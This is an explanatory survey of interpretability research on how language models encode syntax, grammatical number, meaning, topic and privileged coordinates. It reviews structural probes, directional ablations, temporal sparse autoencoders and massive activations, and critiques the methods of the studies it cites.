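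Linguists often describe a sentence as a tree that links each word to the words that depend on it. In "The chef cooked soup", "cooked" links to "chef" and "soup", and "chef" links to "The". The distance between two words is the number of links between them, so "The" and "soup" are three apart.

In 2019, John Hewitt and Christopher Manning introduced the *structural probe*, which looks for these distances in a model's activations. *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026), which applies the probe to recent models, gives its formula as

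d(u, v) = ‖B(h_u − h_v)‖²

Here h_u and h_v are the activations of two words, and B is a matrix with few rows (64 in that paper). Training adjusts B until the squared distances match the tree distances as closely as possible. A standard algorithm then joins the words into the tree that best fits the predicted distances, as *A Non-Linear Structural Probe* (2021) explains.

The distance is squared so that a tree can fit exactly, with each link a step of length one in its own perpendicular direction. If "cooked" is at (0, 0, 0), "chef" at (1, 0, 0), "soup" at (0, 1, 0) and "The" at (1, 0, 1), the squared distance from "The" to "soup" is 3, which matches the three links between them. A sentence of n words needs n − 1 dimensions for this, so 64 dimensions are enough for 65 words. The size of a "syntax subspace" found this way therefore depends on the researchers' choice of B and the length of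 their sentences.

According to *Schrödinger's Tree* (2021), the probe worked well on ELMo and BERT compared with baselines that used only information about individual words. Later work on multilingual BERT found that a single B recovered tree distances in every language tested. *Integrating Linguistic Theory and Neural Language Models* (2022) takes this as evidence that the languages share a subspace for syntax.

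*Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025) raises the possibility that the probe relies on simpler cues than abstract syntax. For example, neighbouring words are often linked in the syntax tree, so the probe could find many correct links from word order alone. Researchers keep such probes small so that they do not "dig" for information (*Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, 2021), but a 64-row B for Llama-3-8B would still contain 262,144 trained numbers. The probe also does not test whether the model uses the trees.

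### Grammatical number

Hao and Linzen (2023), in *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number*, tested use directly. They hid the main verb in sentences such as "The author that the teachers admire is happy" and checked whether BERT gave "is" or "are" the higher probability. They used INLP to find a few directions that distinguish singular from plural subjects, then changed the activations to

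h′ = h − αPh

where P is the projector onto those directions. Setting α to 1 erases the number information, which should leave BERT guessing. Setting it to 2 turns a coordinate of 3 into −3, which should make BERT choose the wrong verb.

Applying the intervention to every token at layer 8, with eight directions and α = 5, reduced BERT's accuracy from 91.7% to 15.4%. Guessing would give 50%, so BERT was usually choosing the wrong verb because of the intervention. An α of 5 multiplies each coordinate by −4, which may push activations outside their usual range, but smaller values produced a weaker version of the same pattern.

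Information about grammatical number moves between tokens, however. When the subject was the only word that showed number, changing its activation in any layer up to the sixth brought accuracy close to zero. When another verb also agreed with the subject, as in "The author that admires the teachers is happy", the same change had no effect. At layer 12, directions fitted to the subject's activations no longer worked, but those fitted to the hidden verb's activations reduced accuracy to 7.6%.

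Hao and Linzen also checked for side effects by making the same change to words other than nouns and verbs. BERT predicted those words as well as before, whereas changes along eight random directions multiplied its perplexity by 52.8 on average. This suggests that the subspace holds little besides number, but the comparison may not be fair, because the number directions may move these words much less than the random ones do. With α = 5, the random change moves a typical activation by about half its length.

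*A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* used LEACE and needed only one direction for number in GPT-2-large and Llama 2, so INLP's use of eight directions is not evidence that number is eight-dimensional. The paper also measures how much of the information about number that direction holds. This is difficult because other features can correlate with number. If a model used "walk" only in the plural and "go" only in the singular, the choice of verb would reveal the number even after the direction was removed. The paper breaks such correlations by combining the component of one activation along the direction with the rest of another activation. It then measures the information using the model's own word probabilities instead of a probe. In Llama 2, removing the direction removed 76% of the information about number, but the direction alone supplied only 55% of it.

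One direction was still enough to control the output. When the researchers replaced the activation's component along that direction with one from a singular or plural context, both models gave the matching verb a higher probability almost as often as they normally do for the correct verb. The method failed for grammatical gender in a French GPT-2, which the paper attributes to that model's small size and limited training data.

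### Grammar shared across languages

If a model shares grammatical representations across languages, the same directions should encode the plural or the past tense in many languages. In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) looked for such directions in Llama-3-8B and in Aya-23-8B, which was built to support 23 languages. At the middle layer, they trained a separate linear probe for each grammatical property in each language. They then trained a sparse autoencoder on the same layer and selected the 32 features with the most influence on each probe.

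For some properties, up to half of these features were the same across languages. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark gender. Removing every feature that mattered in at least two languages lowered the average accuracy of Llama's probes to 61%, which Brinkmann and colleagues describe as near chance. Removing only the most widely shared quarter of them lowered it to 64%. The probes appear not to have been retrained after the removals, so the model may hold other copies of the information. But probes trained on different languages came to rely on the same features.

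Brinkmann and colleagues also changed single features while Llama translated between English, French, German and Turkish. Setting one feature to a multiple of its highest normal value often changed the grammar of the translation, for example from present to past tense, and rarely affected the other grammatical properties they measured. For some properties, changing one feature was often not enough. They also had to tune the strength for each property and language, and some outputs broke down. Some features that strongly affected a probe had little effect on what the model wrote.

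Different grammatical properties share some features. On average, two property values shared 13.9% of their multilingual features, while masculine gender and singular number shared 40.6%. Some sharing between these two is expected because languages often mark them together, as in the French pronoun "il".

### Separating a sentence's grammar from its meaning

To separate grammar from meaning, researchers need sentences that match in one and differ in the other. Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026), in *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, built about 2,000 such sets for DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters. For example, "We must carefully observe the rules" and "We can barely see the stars" have the same sequence of parts of speech but unrelated meanings. They averaged the activations of sentences with the same sequence to get a grammar vector, and those of one sentence's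 translations into six languages to get a meaning vector.

They projected one vector or the other out of each sentence's activation, then tested whether a linear classifier could identify the part-of-speech sequence and whether the sentence's English paraphrase was among its three closest matches. The table shows the results at the best layer.

| Vector removed | Sequence identified | Paraphrase found |
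|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 85% |
| Meaning | 85% | 66% |
| Grammar | 10% | 90% |
| Meaning of an unrelated sentence | 85% | 83% |
| Grammar of an unrelated sequence | 81% | 85% |

Each removal damaged the property it targeted but not the other, which is good evidence that the two are separable. On a different measure, whether matched sentences have the same nearest neighbours, the separation was less clear. Removing meaning left grammatical similarity largely intact, but removing grammar made paraphrases noticeably less similar, especially in the middle layers. Acevedo and colleagues suggest that the grammar vector includes information that meaning depends on, such as a noun's position relative to the verb.

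This method doesn't identify one subspace for grammar, because every part-of-speech sequence has its own vector. The two vectors together account for at most about 40% of an activation's squared length in the middle layers. All the sentences had ten words or fewer, and the effects of the removals on generated text were not tested.

In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) looked for one subspace for meaning and another for grammar in models with 160 million to 1.5 billion parameters. They trained a rotation of the activation space so that paraphrases were close together in one block of the new coordinates, and sentences with the same grammatical template were close together in another. For comparison, they sorted each model's original coordinates into two groups without rotating them.

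Each subspace's score is its advantage over the other at finding the right kind of match. A score of 0 means both subspaces do equally well, and 1 means the other finds no such matches. Sorting the original coordinates gave 0.33 for grammar and 0.16 for meaning, while the rotation gave 0.85 and 0.67. (The paper attributes these figures to Pythia-410M in one place and GPT-2 XL in another.) Grammar and meaning therefore separate much better along mixtures of coordinates than along individual ones. A more general linear map, which doesn't keep the two subspaces perpendicular, scored higher on grammar (0.94) but not on meaning.

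Saha and colleagues tested retrieval but not text generation in their language models. They also note that paraphrases share many words, so the meaning subspace may partly encode vocabulary. Some evidence for a grammatical subspace comes from a method that uses no labels. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* describes a 32-dimensional subspace that seems to encode a token's syntactic role, such as whether it is the subject or ends a clause.

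### Do concepts lie in low-variance directions?

In the same paper as their unsuccessful test of cross-language alignment, Acharya and colleagues propose that concepts lie in directions of low variance, where they "whisper", while syntax lies in directions of high variance, where it "shouts". Such a rule would save researchers from searching for each property separately.

The variance here is not that of the activations. It comes from the output matrix, which has a row γ for each token in the vocabulary. Acharya and colleagues calculate

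Σ = average of γγᵀ + λI

over the tokens of one language, where λ is a small constant and I is the identity matrix. The eigenvectors of Σ are directions ranked by how much squared length the rows have along them.

The study tested 27 concepts in 17 models, including verb forms, other grammatical contrasts, language pairs, and semantic contrasts such as male versus female and country versus capital. Each concept's direction v is the average difference between the final-layer activations for paired words, with each word run through the model separately. The share of v's squared length along a unit eigenvector u is (v·u)²/‖v‖².

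To get a curve, they add up these shares from the highest-variance eigenvector to the lowest and plot the running total against the running share of the variance. The *Gini deviation* is the signed area between this curve and the diagonal. It was negative in all 17 models, with a mean of −0.282, so the high-variance directions hold a smaller share of the concept directions' energy than of the variance.

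But random directions score below zero too. Suppose there are two eigenvectors, with 75% and 25% of the variance. A random direction has, on average, half its energy along each, so its curve reaches only 50% of the energy at 75% of the variance, which gives a Gini deviation of −0.125. Acharya and colleagues report the random baseline for the nine Qwen models, and it averages about −0.18, compared with −0.31 for the concepts. The effect in these models is real, but random directions score more than half as far below zero as the concepts do.

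On average, the curve reaches half of its energy at a 0.926 share of the variance for concepts and 0.758 for random directions. Three models don't fit this pattern. Both values are 0.771 in Llama-3.2-3B, while the value for concepts is slightly lower than for random directions in Llama-3.2-1B and much lower in OLMoE (0.620 against 0.736).

Subtracting activations could also produce the pattern artificially, because it cancels whatever two words share, and the words may share most along high-variance directions. Acharya and colleagues therefore tried two methods without subtraction. Sparse-autoencoder features scored between −0.193 and −0.276 in three models. The weights of linear probes scored −0.167 in Llama-3.2-3B and −0.185 in Qwen2.5-3B. But random directions in Qwen2.5-3B score −0.175, so the probe check provides almost no support in that model. The autoencoder scores also need to be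 compared with random directions before they can rule out the artefact.

### Is syntax in a different band?

To test whether high-variance directions matter more for grammar, Acharya and colleagues split each concept vector into parts along the top 10%, the middle 80% and the bottom 10% of eigenvectors. They added one part at a time to the activations at four layers and measured the model's perplexity on ten Wikipedia passages. In Gemma-2-2B, at a steering strength of 20, the top part raised perplexity by 4.8% and the bottom part by 1.8%. In Llama-3.1-8B, at a strength of 5, the increases were 383% and 223%.

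Llama-3.2-3B showed a similar difference at low strength, but Qwen2.5-3B and Mistral-7B did not. In Qwen, at a strength of 20, the top part raised perplexity by 82% and the bottom part by about 197,000%. Acharya and colleagues acknowledge that they chose which strengths to highlight after seeing all the results.

Even where the top part did more damage, the cause may be its larger eigenvalues rather than grammar. At the final layer, a step of length one along an eigenvector changes the token scores by a mean squared amount equal to its eigenvalue, ignoring λ and the final normalisation. Steps of the same length would therefore disturb predictions more along the top directions, whether or not those directions relate to grammar.

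Their other test is more direct. They trained probes to identify 13 parts of speech in English sentences, using only the top tenth or the bottom tenth of directions:

| Model | Top tenth | Bottom tenth | Random tenth | All directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 55.4% | 50.6% | 52.6% | 81.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 62.8% | 57.6% | 58.4% | 83.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64.1% | 62.5% | 60.2% | 83.3% |
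| Mistral-7B | 62.4% | 60.7% | 60.6% | 85.9% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 56.0% | 53.6% | 53.7% | 78.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 57.2% | 55.5% | 56.2% | 82.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 55.7% | 57.6% | 55.5% | 78.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 57.2% | 58.6% | 57.5% | 81.3% |

The top tenth did better in six of the eight models. Both Qwen 2.5 models showed the reverse, and still did when the researchers used 5% or 20% of the directions. Qwen3-4B also showed the reverse on Chinese text. The differences are at most 5.2 points, while using all the directions scores about 20 points or more above either tenth. Part of speech is therefore spread across the whole space, with a slight bias towards high-variance directions in most of these models.

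This bias doesn't show that syntax and concepts occupy different bands. Verb forms are grammatical, but their directions did not differ detectably from the semantic ones (p = 0.73), and Acharya and colleagues describe all the concept types as leaning towards low variance about equally. If syntax as a whole were in the high-variance band, verb forms should have been there too.

The contrast may instead come from the two methods. The concept directions are differences between words shown in isolation, which have no role in a sentence, while the part-of-speech probes classified words in full sentences. A fair comparison would run the same probes on labels for meaning, such as whether a noun refers to an animal. Llama-3.2-3B is also a problem for the theory. It has the largest part-of-speech gap of the eight models, but its concept directions reach half their energy at the same point as random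 directions.

### Concept and token subspaces

Researchers can also look for meaning by starting with the attention heads that copy it. Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, used two kinds of head that earlier work had found in Llama-2-7B. *Concept induction heads* copy the meaning of an earlier word, and *token induction heads* copy its exact tokens. Each head reads from the residual stream through a matrix V and writes back through a matrix O, so the product OV determines what it copies. Adding these products for the top 80 heads of one kind gives a matrix

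L = sum of OV

which they call a concept lens or a token lens. Multiplying an activation by L brings out the information that those heads copy.

Feucht and colleagues tested the lenses on analogies. If the activations represent capitals consistently, Athens − Greece + China should be closest to Beijing. The concept lens gave the right answer up to 80% of the time, compared with 47% for unaltered activations. For changes of spelling, such as coding − code + dance = dancing, accuracy was about 80% with the token lens and 30% without it.

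Plurals show how this division differs from one between grammar and meaning. Both lenses worked for plural nouns, but only the token lens worked for verb pairs such as "search" and "searches". The ending of "cows" changes what the noun means, while the ending of "searches" mainly marks agreement with the subject. A model may therefore represent number partly as meaning in nouns but mostly as form in verbs.

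Each lens mainly changes the relative sizes of directions rather than projecting onto a small subspace. A single head can pass on at most 128 dimensions, but 80 heads together cover all 4,096. Feucht and colleagues found that keeping only a lens's 256 strongest directions did not reduce its accuracy on the analogies, so a much smaller subspace is enough for this task. They did not measure how much the concept and token subspaces overlap. Two random 256-dimensional subspaces would share 16 dimensions on average, so a much smaller overlap would be evidence that Llama keeps the concept and token subspaces apart.

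## Is topic carried by the directions that change slowly?

The directions that change slowly only partly correspond to topic. The subject of a text is easier to read from the part of its activations that changes slowly, and some slow directions seem to follow subject matter, but others follow formatting, writing style or the source of the text. The clearest results also come from averaging over many tokens, so they don't establish that each token's activation has a separate topic subspace.

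### Topic lasts longer than grammar

A passage about the heart usually stays on that subject for many sentences, while the part of speech changes with almost every word. *Integrating Topics and Syntax* (Griffiths, Steyvers and colleagues, 2004) used this difference to separate topic from grammar without labels. Its statistical model generates text one word at a time, first picking a class for each word based on the class of the previous word. Most classes are grammatical, such as prepositions or pronouns, and each has its own list of words. One class is for content words, and for these the model picks a topic from the document's mix of topics, then a word from that topic. Fitted to ordinary text, the model found recognisable grammatical classes, along with topics such as one containing "blood", "heart" and "lungs".

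The division between topic words and grammatical words depends on the texts. In a collection of machine-learning papers, words such as "model" and "algorithm" fell into the grammatical classes because nearly every paper uses them. The same difficulty arose with tailcalled's sample, which was mostly maths problems.

Tamkin, Jurafsky and Goodman (2020), in *Language Through a Prism*, looked for the same difference in BERT's activations. They treated each coordinate's values over a text as a signal and split it into cosine waves. The lowest band contained waves with cycles of at least 256 tokens, along with a constant term equal to the coordinate's average over the text. The highest band contained waves with cycles of one or two tokens. A linear probe identified a text's topic best from the lowest band and parts of speech best from the highest.

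*Spectral Probing* (Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and Plank, 2022) repeated the test. Probes identified the topic of newsgroup posts with 41.3% accuracy from unfiltered activations and 71.2% from the lowest frequency band. Probes for parts of speech did better with more than one band, reaching 95.9% with a filter trained to weight all the frequencies, compared with 90.7% from the best single band. That filter favoured high frequencies but kept some low ones.

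These results link topic to slow changes in the activations across a text, but they don't identify a subspace that carries it. The filter keeps all 768 of BERT's coordinates and only limits how fast each one can change. It also gives every token information from the whole text, which probably explains much of the gain. If each token carries a weak topic signal, averaging hundreds of tokens will make that signal clear, whatever directions it lies along.

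### The timescale of a direction

A preliminary experiment that appeared on LessWrong in 2026 looked for slow directions instead. It used the residual stream at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model with 2,304 coordinates, and 5,000 web documents of 1,024 tokens each. Its author measured the *timescale* of a direction in four steps:

1. Project every activation in a document onto the direction, which gives one number per token.

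2. Subtract the document's average from these numbers.

3. Calculate the correlation between each number and the one k tokens later, for many values of k, and average the results over documents.

4. Take the smallest k at which the correlation falls below a fixed threshold.

To find directions with long timescales, the author looked for those that maximise the ratio

vᵀCv / vᵀC₀v

Here C₀ is the covariance matrix of the activations, and C combines the covariances between activations several tokens apart. The ratio is high when a direction's value at one token predicts its values at later ones. Dividing by the direction's variance prevents the method from choosing directions just because their variance is high. The solutions satisfy the generalized eigenvalue problem Cv = μC₀v, where μ is the ratio.

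The author fitted 256 directions this way and measured their timescales on new documents. The 90th-percentile timescale was 17 tokens, compared with one token for random directions and for PCA components. The author then calculated how far each direction's timescale exceeded the median for random directions. About 31 directions accounted for 80% of the total excess.

The whole subspace spanned by these 31 directions is slow, not just the directions the method picked. Random mixtures of them had a median timescale of 25 tokens, compared with 1.5 for mixtures of the top 31 PCA components. All 512 sampled mixtures of the slow directions were slower than 95% of random directions in the full space. However, 31 is not a natural boundary. The slowest direction had a timescale of 492 tokens, mixtures of the five slowest had a median of 116, and mixtures of only the 17th to 31st still had a median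 of 14.

When the author shuffled the tokens within each document, the 90th-percentile timescale fell from 17 tokens to one. This shows that the timescale depends on word order, but not that the model tracks topic. If the first half of a page is a recipe and the second half a privacy notice, cooking words cluster in the first half. A direction that responded only to individual cooking words would therefore have a long timescale too, and shuffling would shorten it. A direction that tracked only a token's position in the document would also pass this test. The author plans to shuffle whole sentences and use paraphrases to reduce the effect of clustered words.

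### What the slow subspace contains

Judging by the passages where their values were highest and lowest, the slow directions mostly tracked the text's register, domain and formatting, the template of the website it came from, and artifacts of web scraping. One typical label was "legal and privacy boilerplate". Some of this relates to topic, but much of it concerns the kind of page the text is on. The labels are rough because they come from a few examples and simple text-matching rules.

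Removing the slow directions destroyed nearly all the persistence in a separate set of slow directions fitted to other documents. But removing the same number of top PCA components destroyed just as much of it. Removing 256 random directions made little difference, though this is a weak control because those directions hold only about 11% of the activations' squared length on average. The comparison with PCA is more informative and suggests that persistence depends on high-variance directions in general.

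This can happen even though each PCA component changes quickly on its own, because a slow signal can be spread across several fast components. Suppose four PCA components have equal variance, and a quarter of each one's variance comes from the same slow signal. The rest is fast noise that cancels when we add the four together. Each component has a correlation of 0.25 with its later values, but their sum contains only the slow signal, so its correlation is 1. Removing the four components also removes the slow signal.

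The measured overlaps fit this explanation. The slow subspace shares 16.1 of its 31 dimensions with the top 256 PCA components, whereas a random subspace would share 3.4. It shares 2.8 dimensions with the top 31 components, compared with 0.4 by chance. The slow directions therefore tend to have high variance but mostly lie outside the top 31 components. If grammar also tends to lie in high-variance directions, as Acharya and colleagues propose, variance will not separate grammar from slower content.

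The author also found that the slow directions lie unusually close to the directions in which attention heads write. This closeness is plausible because attention is the only part of the model that moves information between tokens, but it doesn't show that attention maintains the slow signals.

### A topic that never changes

Subtracting each document's average can make us miss the topic entirely. Suppose recipes and contracts are equally common, and a direction has an average value of 5 in recipes and −5 in contracts, with independent noise of variance 1 at every token. The direction's total variance is 26, and the covariance between two tokens of the same document is 25. Their ratio is 25/26, or about 0.96, so the direction is extremely persistent by this measure. But once we subtract each document's average, only noise remains, and the timescale drops to one token.

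The experiment may have missed directions that distinguish pages about cooking from pages about law. The method for finding slow directions subtracts the average over all training tokens, so such a direction would be a strong candidate. But the author then ranked the candidates by their timescales within documents, which would put it near the bottom. The 31 directions are therefore the ones that change slowly within a web page. This may be why boilerplate is so prominent among the results, since a page often contains a block of it alongside other text.

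The subtraction removes the constant part, which gives Tamkin and colleagues' lowest band much of its information. Keeping that part would preserve the information but also bring back the effects of a document's source and formatting, which often stay constant too. Joining documents on different topics from the same source would address both problems, because the topic would then change within each text while the source stayed the same.

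### Temporal sparse autoencoders

The other main approach uses *sparse autoencoders*, which Brinkmann and colleagues used to find grammatical features. These small networks work in two steps:

f = σ(W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂f + b₂

The first step turns the activation x into a list of feature values f. The function σ sets negative values to zero and keeps only the largest of the rest. The second step uses these values to rebuild the activation as x̂, with one column of W₂ as the direction for each feature. Training makes x̂ as close as possible to x. For Gemma-2-2B, a typical sparse autoencoder turns 2,304 numbers into about 16,000 features, of which around 20 are active at each token. Sparse autoencoders suit a model that stores its features in superposition.

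An ordinary sparse autoencoder processes each token separately. *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) shows that this amounts to assuming that the features at different tokens are independent, but in real activations they are not. The subspace spanned by the previous 500 activations in a text captured up to 80% of the variance of the next one. Unrelated text would also capture some of the variance, but 500 random directions capture only 22% in a space as wide as Gemma-2-2B's.

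Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, changed the training to make some features persist. They assigned 20% of the features to a high-level group and the remaining 80% to a low-level group. The high-level features must rebuild the activation as well as they can by themselves, and the low-level features then help with what is left. A further term, called a contrastive loss, applies only to the high-level group:

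loss for text i = −log [ exp(s(zᵢ, zᵢ′)) / Σⱼ exp(s(zᵢ, zⱼ′)) ]

Here zᵢ is the list of high-level feature values at a token of text i, and zᵢ′ is the same list at the previous token. The sum runs over all the texts in a training batch, and s is the cosine between two lists. A second term does the same with the two tokens swapped. The loss is low when adjacent tokens of one text have similar features and tokens of different texts do not. In a batch of two texts, the loss is 0.37 if the cosine is 0.9 within a text and 0.1 between texts, and 0.69 if both cosines are 0.5.

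Bhalla and colleagues tested the features on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. They took the last 20 tokens of each question and trained probes to identify the question's category, the question itself, and each token's part of speech. The temporal autoencoders did clearly better than two other kinds of sparse autoencoder on category and question identity, and about as well on part of speech. One of the other two kinds, the Matryoshka autoencoder, has the same 20/80 split but no contrastive loss.

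In an appendix, Bhalla and colleagues report that the high-level features held more information about category and question identity than the other group did, but that both groups held equal amounts about part of speech. They attribute the equal amounts to the requirement that the high-level features rebuild the activation by themselves. Keeping only the high-level features would therefore also keep much of the grammatical information.

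The high-level features affect the model's output. Bhalla and colleagues steered Gemma-2-2B with 30 of them and had another language model grade the results. Steering with these features gave a better combination of coherent text and intended content than steering with features from other sparse autoencoders. But the grader compared each output with the feature description supplied for that autoencoder, and one competing autoencoder had more specific descriptions, which were harder to match.

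### How much of the split does the training build in?

The directions that change slowly carry a good deal of the topic. The high-level features are smoother and can identify a question, as expected, because the contrastive loss rewards features that stay the same within a text and differ between texts. Their ability to identify the subject category is better evidence, since training never uses subject labels. But different texts usually have different subjects, so features that distinguish texts will often distinguish subjects too.

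Bhalla and colleagues also tried several variants of their method on Pythia-160M. The table shows how each changed the accuracy of probes that used five features.

| Change to the method | Category | Question identity | Part of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare with a random recent token, not the previous one | −2 points | +11 points | −10 points |
| Put half of the features in the high-level group | +2 | +9 | −8 |
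| Only penalise changes between adjacent tokens | −7 | −10 | +1 |

In the first variant, the comparison token could be up to about 25 tokens back. This longer range helped probes identify the particular question but not its category. It should have helped with category if the loss mainly extracted subject matter. The last variant encourages smoothness but does not push different texts apart. It did worse on both category and question identity, so smoothness alone explains only part of the original method's success.

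The appendix also compares the two groups' smoothness with that of the corresponding groups in a Matryoshka autoencoder. Lower numbers mean smoother features.

| Measure | Temporal, high-level | Temporal, low-level | Matryoshka, high-level | Matryoshka, low-level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest jump between tokens | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| Fourier | 0.75 | 0.91 | 0.77 | 0.89 |
| Wavelet | 3.85 | 13.96 | 7.94 | 9.17 |
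| Moving average | 3.17 | 8.21 | 5.87 | 4.99 |

Without the contrastive loss, the difference in smoothness is nearly as large on the Fourier measure, which compares fast and slow variation over a whole text, but much smaller or reversed on the other three measures. Most of the evidence therefore suggests that the loss creates the difference.

The split may also be hard to reproduce. In *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) trained their own temporal autoencoders on the same two models. For Gemma-2-2B, they got the same values for the largest jump as Bhalla and colleagues, 0.10 for high-level features and 0.15 for low-level ones. But for Pythia-160M, the high-level features were less smooth than the low-level ones, at 0.18 against 0.11, whereas Bhalla and colleagues had found 0.09 and 0.17.

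### Learning the timescales instead

Luo and colleagues avoid choosing a slow group in advance. Their autoencoder gives each feature a memory,

hₜ = λhₜ₋₁ + (1 − λ)aₜ

where aₜ is the feature's value at the current token and hₜ is a running average, from which the autoencoder rebuilds the activation. It learns a separate λ for each feature, and a higher λ means a longer memory. Most features ended up with short memories, and a small minority with long ones.

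To test whether the slow features follow the subject, they joined MMLU segments from different subjects and trained probes to identify the current subject at each token. They tested the probes on separate documents, so memorising particular questions would not help. The table gives AUROC scores for Gemma-2-2B; a score of 0.5 is chance.

| Features | Using 1% of features | Using all features |
|---|---|---|
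| Ordinary autoencoder, random order | 0.52 | 0.79 |
| Ordinary, with a running average (λ = 0.9), random order | 0.64 | 0.91 |
| Ordinary, with λ learned afterwards, slowest first | 0.55 | 0.81 |
| Persistent autoencoder, random order | 0.56 | 0.83 |
| Persistent autoencoder, slowest first | 0.80 | 0.83 |

The slowest 1% of features in the persistent autoencoder (164 features) carry nearly as much information about the subject as the whole dictionary. This is good evidence that slowness can be used to find subject-related features without labels. But the slowest features of an ordinary autoencoder carry hardly more information about the subject than random ones, so this information is concentrated in the slow features only when the features and their memories are trained together. A plain running average of all the ordinary autoencoder's features gets the highest score in the table, which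 suggests that much of the benefit comes from combining information over many tokens.

Another of their tests supports this. In a text made from four sentences on different subjects, they compared the slow features' running averages at different tokens. The average similarity was 0.57 higher between tokens in the same sentence than between tokens in different sentences. The difference was only 0.03 when they compared the same features' values at single tokens, without the running average. The running average is part of the autoencoder, not the language model, so these features are not a topic subspace that researchers could project out of a single activation.

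Luo and colleagues found that slower features were active more often than expected at punctuation and conjunctions, while faster ones were active more often at nouns. In Griffiths and colleagues' model, by contrast, only content words carry the topic. A language model can gather information about earlier text at a comma or full stop, so a word's role in a sentence is a poor guide to what its activation contains.

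In their best test for subject matter, Luo and colleagues followed a segment of MMLU questions with a new document on either the same subject or a different one. Because the document changed in both cases, a feature that only recognised the original document would not distinguish them. For each feature, they examined a group of eight others that tended to be active near it. These groups were more active when the subject continued, and the difference lasted up to 256 tokens into the new document. Random features with similar timescales and activity levels showed no difference, so a long timescale alone does not make a feature follow the subject.

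## Do single coordinates stand for particular subjects?

Some coordinates are more strongly associated with particular subjects, but there is no good evidence that any single coordinate stands for one subject. In *Embracing Anisotropy*, Roh, Cho and Kim (2026) argue that some coordinates do stand for particular subjects, and that researchers can find them just by looking for large values. However, their method ranks mostly the same coordinates highest for biology as for mathematics, and some of these probably matter for every kind of text.

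### Why coordinates should not matter

In theory, coordinates have no special status, because rotating the residual stream and the matrices together leaves the model's outputs unchanged. Suppose an activation is (3, 4) and a later layer reads it with the weights (1, 0), getting 3. If we rotate both by 90 degrees, the activation becomes (−4, 3) and the weights become (0, 1), so the layer still gets 3. If training were equally likely to produce any rotated version of a model, a typical feature would lie along a random direction and spread over all the coordinates. In Llama-3-8B, each coordinate would receive about 1/64 of the feature's strength.

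In real models, some coordinates stand out, and researchers call this a *privileged basis*. In 2023, Anthropic studied a model with 200 million parameters and 1,280 coordinates, 20 to 60 of which reached absolute values above 6 in a typical layer. To avoid relying on a cut-off, Anthropic also measured kurtosis, which for values that average zero is the mean fourth power divided by the square of the mean square. Kurtosis should be about 3 if features lie along random directions. A single value of 100 among 999 values of 1 or −1 raises it to about 830. The model's kurtosis was far above 3 but fell to almost exactly 3 after a random rotation of the activations, so the large values were aligned with the model's own coordinates.

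Anthropic ruled out the normalisation step before each layer as the cause of the large values, which remained when the researchers used a version that treats all directions alike. They also ruled out rounding error, because rotating a trained model barely changed its loss, and models trained with random rotations between the stream and the layers learned just as well.

This left Adam, the algorithm that adjusted the model's weights during training, as the main suspected cause. Ordinary gradient descent changes the weights in proportion to the gradient, so a gradient of (10, 1) produces a step in the direction (10, 1). Adam divides each weight's step by the typical size of that weight's recent gradients, so its step is closer to (1, 1). If we rotate the axes so that the same gradient becomes (10.05, 0), Adam steps straight along it. Unlike gradient descent, Adam therefore takes a path through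 training that depends on the choice of axes.

Anthropic did not test this directly, but Diego Caples and Rob Neuhaus did in *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*. They trained the same 12-million-parameter model on children's stories with Adam and with gradient descent, which needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss. Excess kurtosis, which is kurtosis minus 3, rose above 100 with Adam and stayed near 0 with gradient descent. This is strong evidence about the cause in a small model, but the experiment did not test whether the large coordinates mean anything.

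### Massive activations

The most extreme values are the massive activations that Delisle and Tan found to dominate the variance. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) defines them as values above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median size in the same layer. In Llama-2-7B, at most four of the roughly 40,000 values for a short text were massive activations. These were always in coordinates 1415 and 2533, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break.

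When Sun and colleagues set these four values to zero at the layer where they first appear, the model's average accuracy on five benchmarks fell from 68.95% to 36.75%. When they instead set each value to its average, accuracy was 68.94%. As in Delisle and Tan's tests, the model depends on these values, but they carry almost no information about the text.

In *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) found the same in Gemma-2-2B, one of the models that Roh and colleagues later used. Setting its massive activations to zero raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 8.05 to 101.73, while setting them to their averages left it at 8.05. Some models depend much less on massive activations. In Gemma-3-12B, setting them to zero raised perplexity only from 5.49 to 5.52.

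Roh and colleagues' other main model, Qwen3-8B, also has massive activations. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) reports that the feed-forward part of layer 7 adds them to the residual stream and the last two of the 36 layers cancel them. In between, they hardly change and act like fixed parameters. It also reports that a different normalisation can suppress them without making a model worse. But small models in *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) still developed massive activations when given a separate, protected channel for their answers.

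Removing a whole coordinate at every layer can be even more damaging. In *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning*, Li (2026) fixed coordinates 788, 1384 and 4062 of Llama-3-8B at zero or at their median for each layer. On eight samples of general text, the loss rose from 3.2 to 14.1, which is worse than the loss of about 11.8 from giving every token in the vocabulary the same probability. Fixing random coordinates raised the loss by at most 0.18. A coordinate can therefore be essential without having anything to do with a particular subject.

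### Setting one coordinate to zero

Roh and colleagues used MMLU's 57 subjects, with 50 questions per subject for choosing coordinates and another 50 for testing. They set one coordinate at a time to zero in every layer and measured how far accuracy fell on the test questions. The two instruction-following models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-8B, scored 56.53% and 73.30% with no coordinates set to zero.

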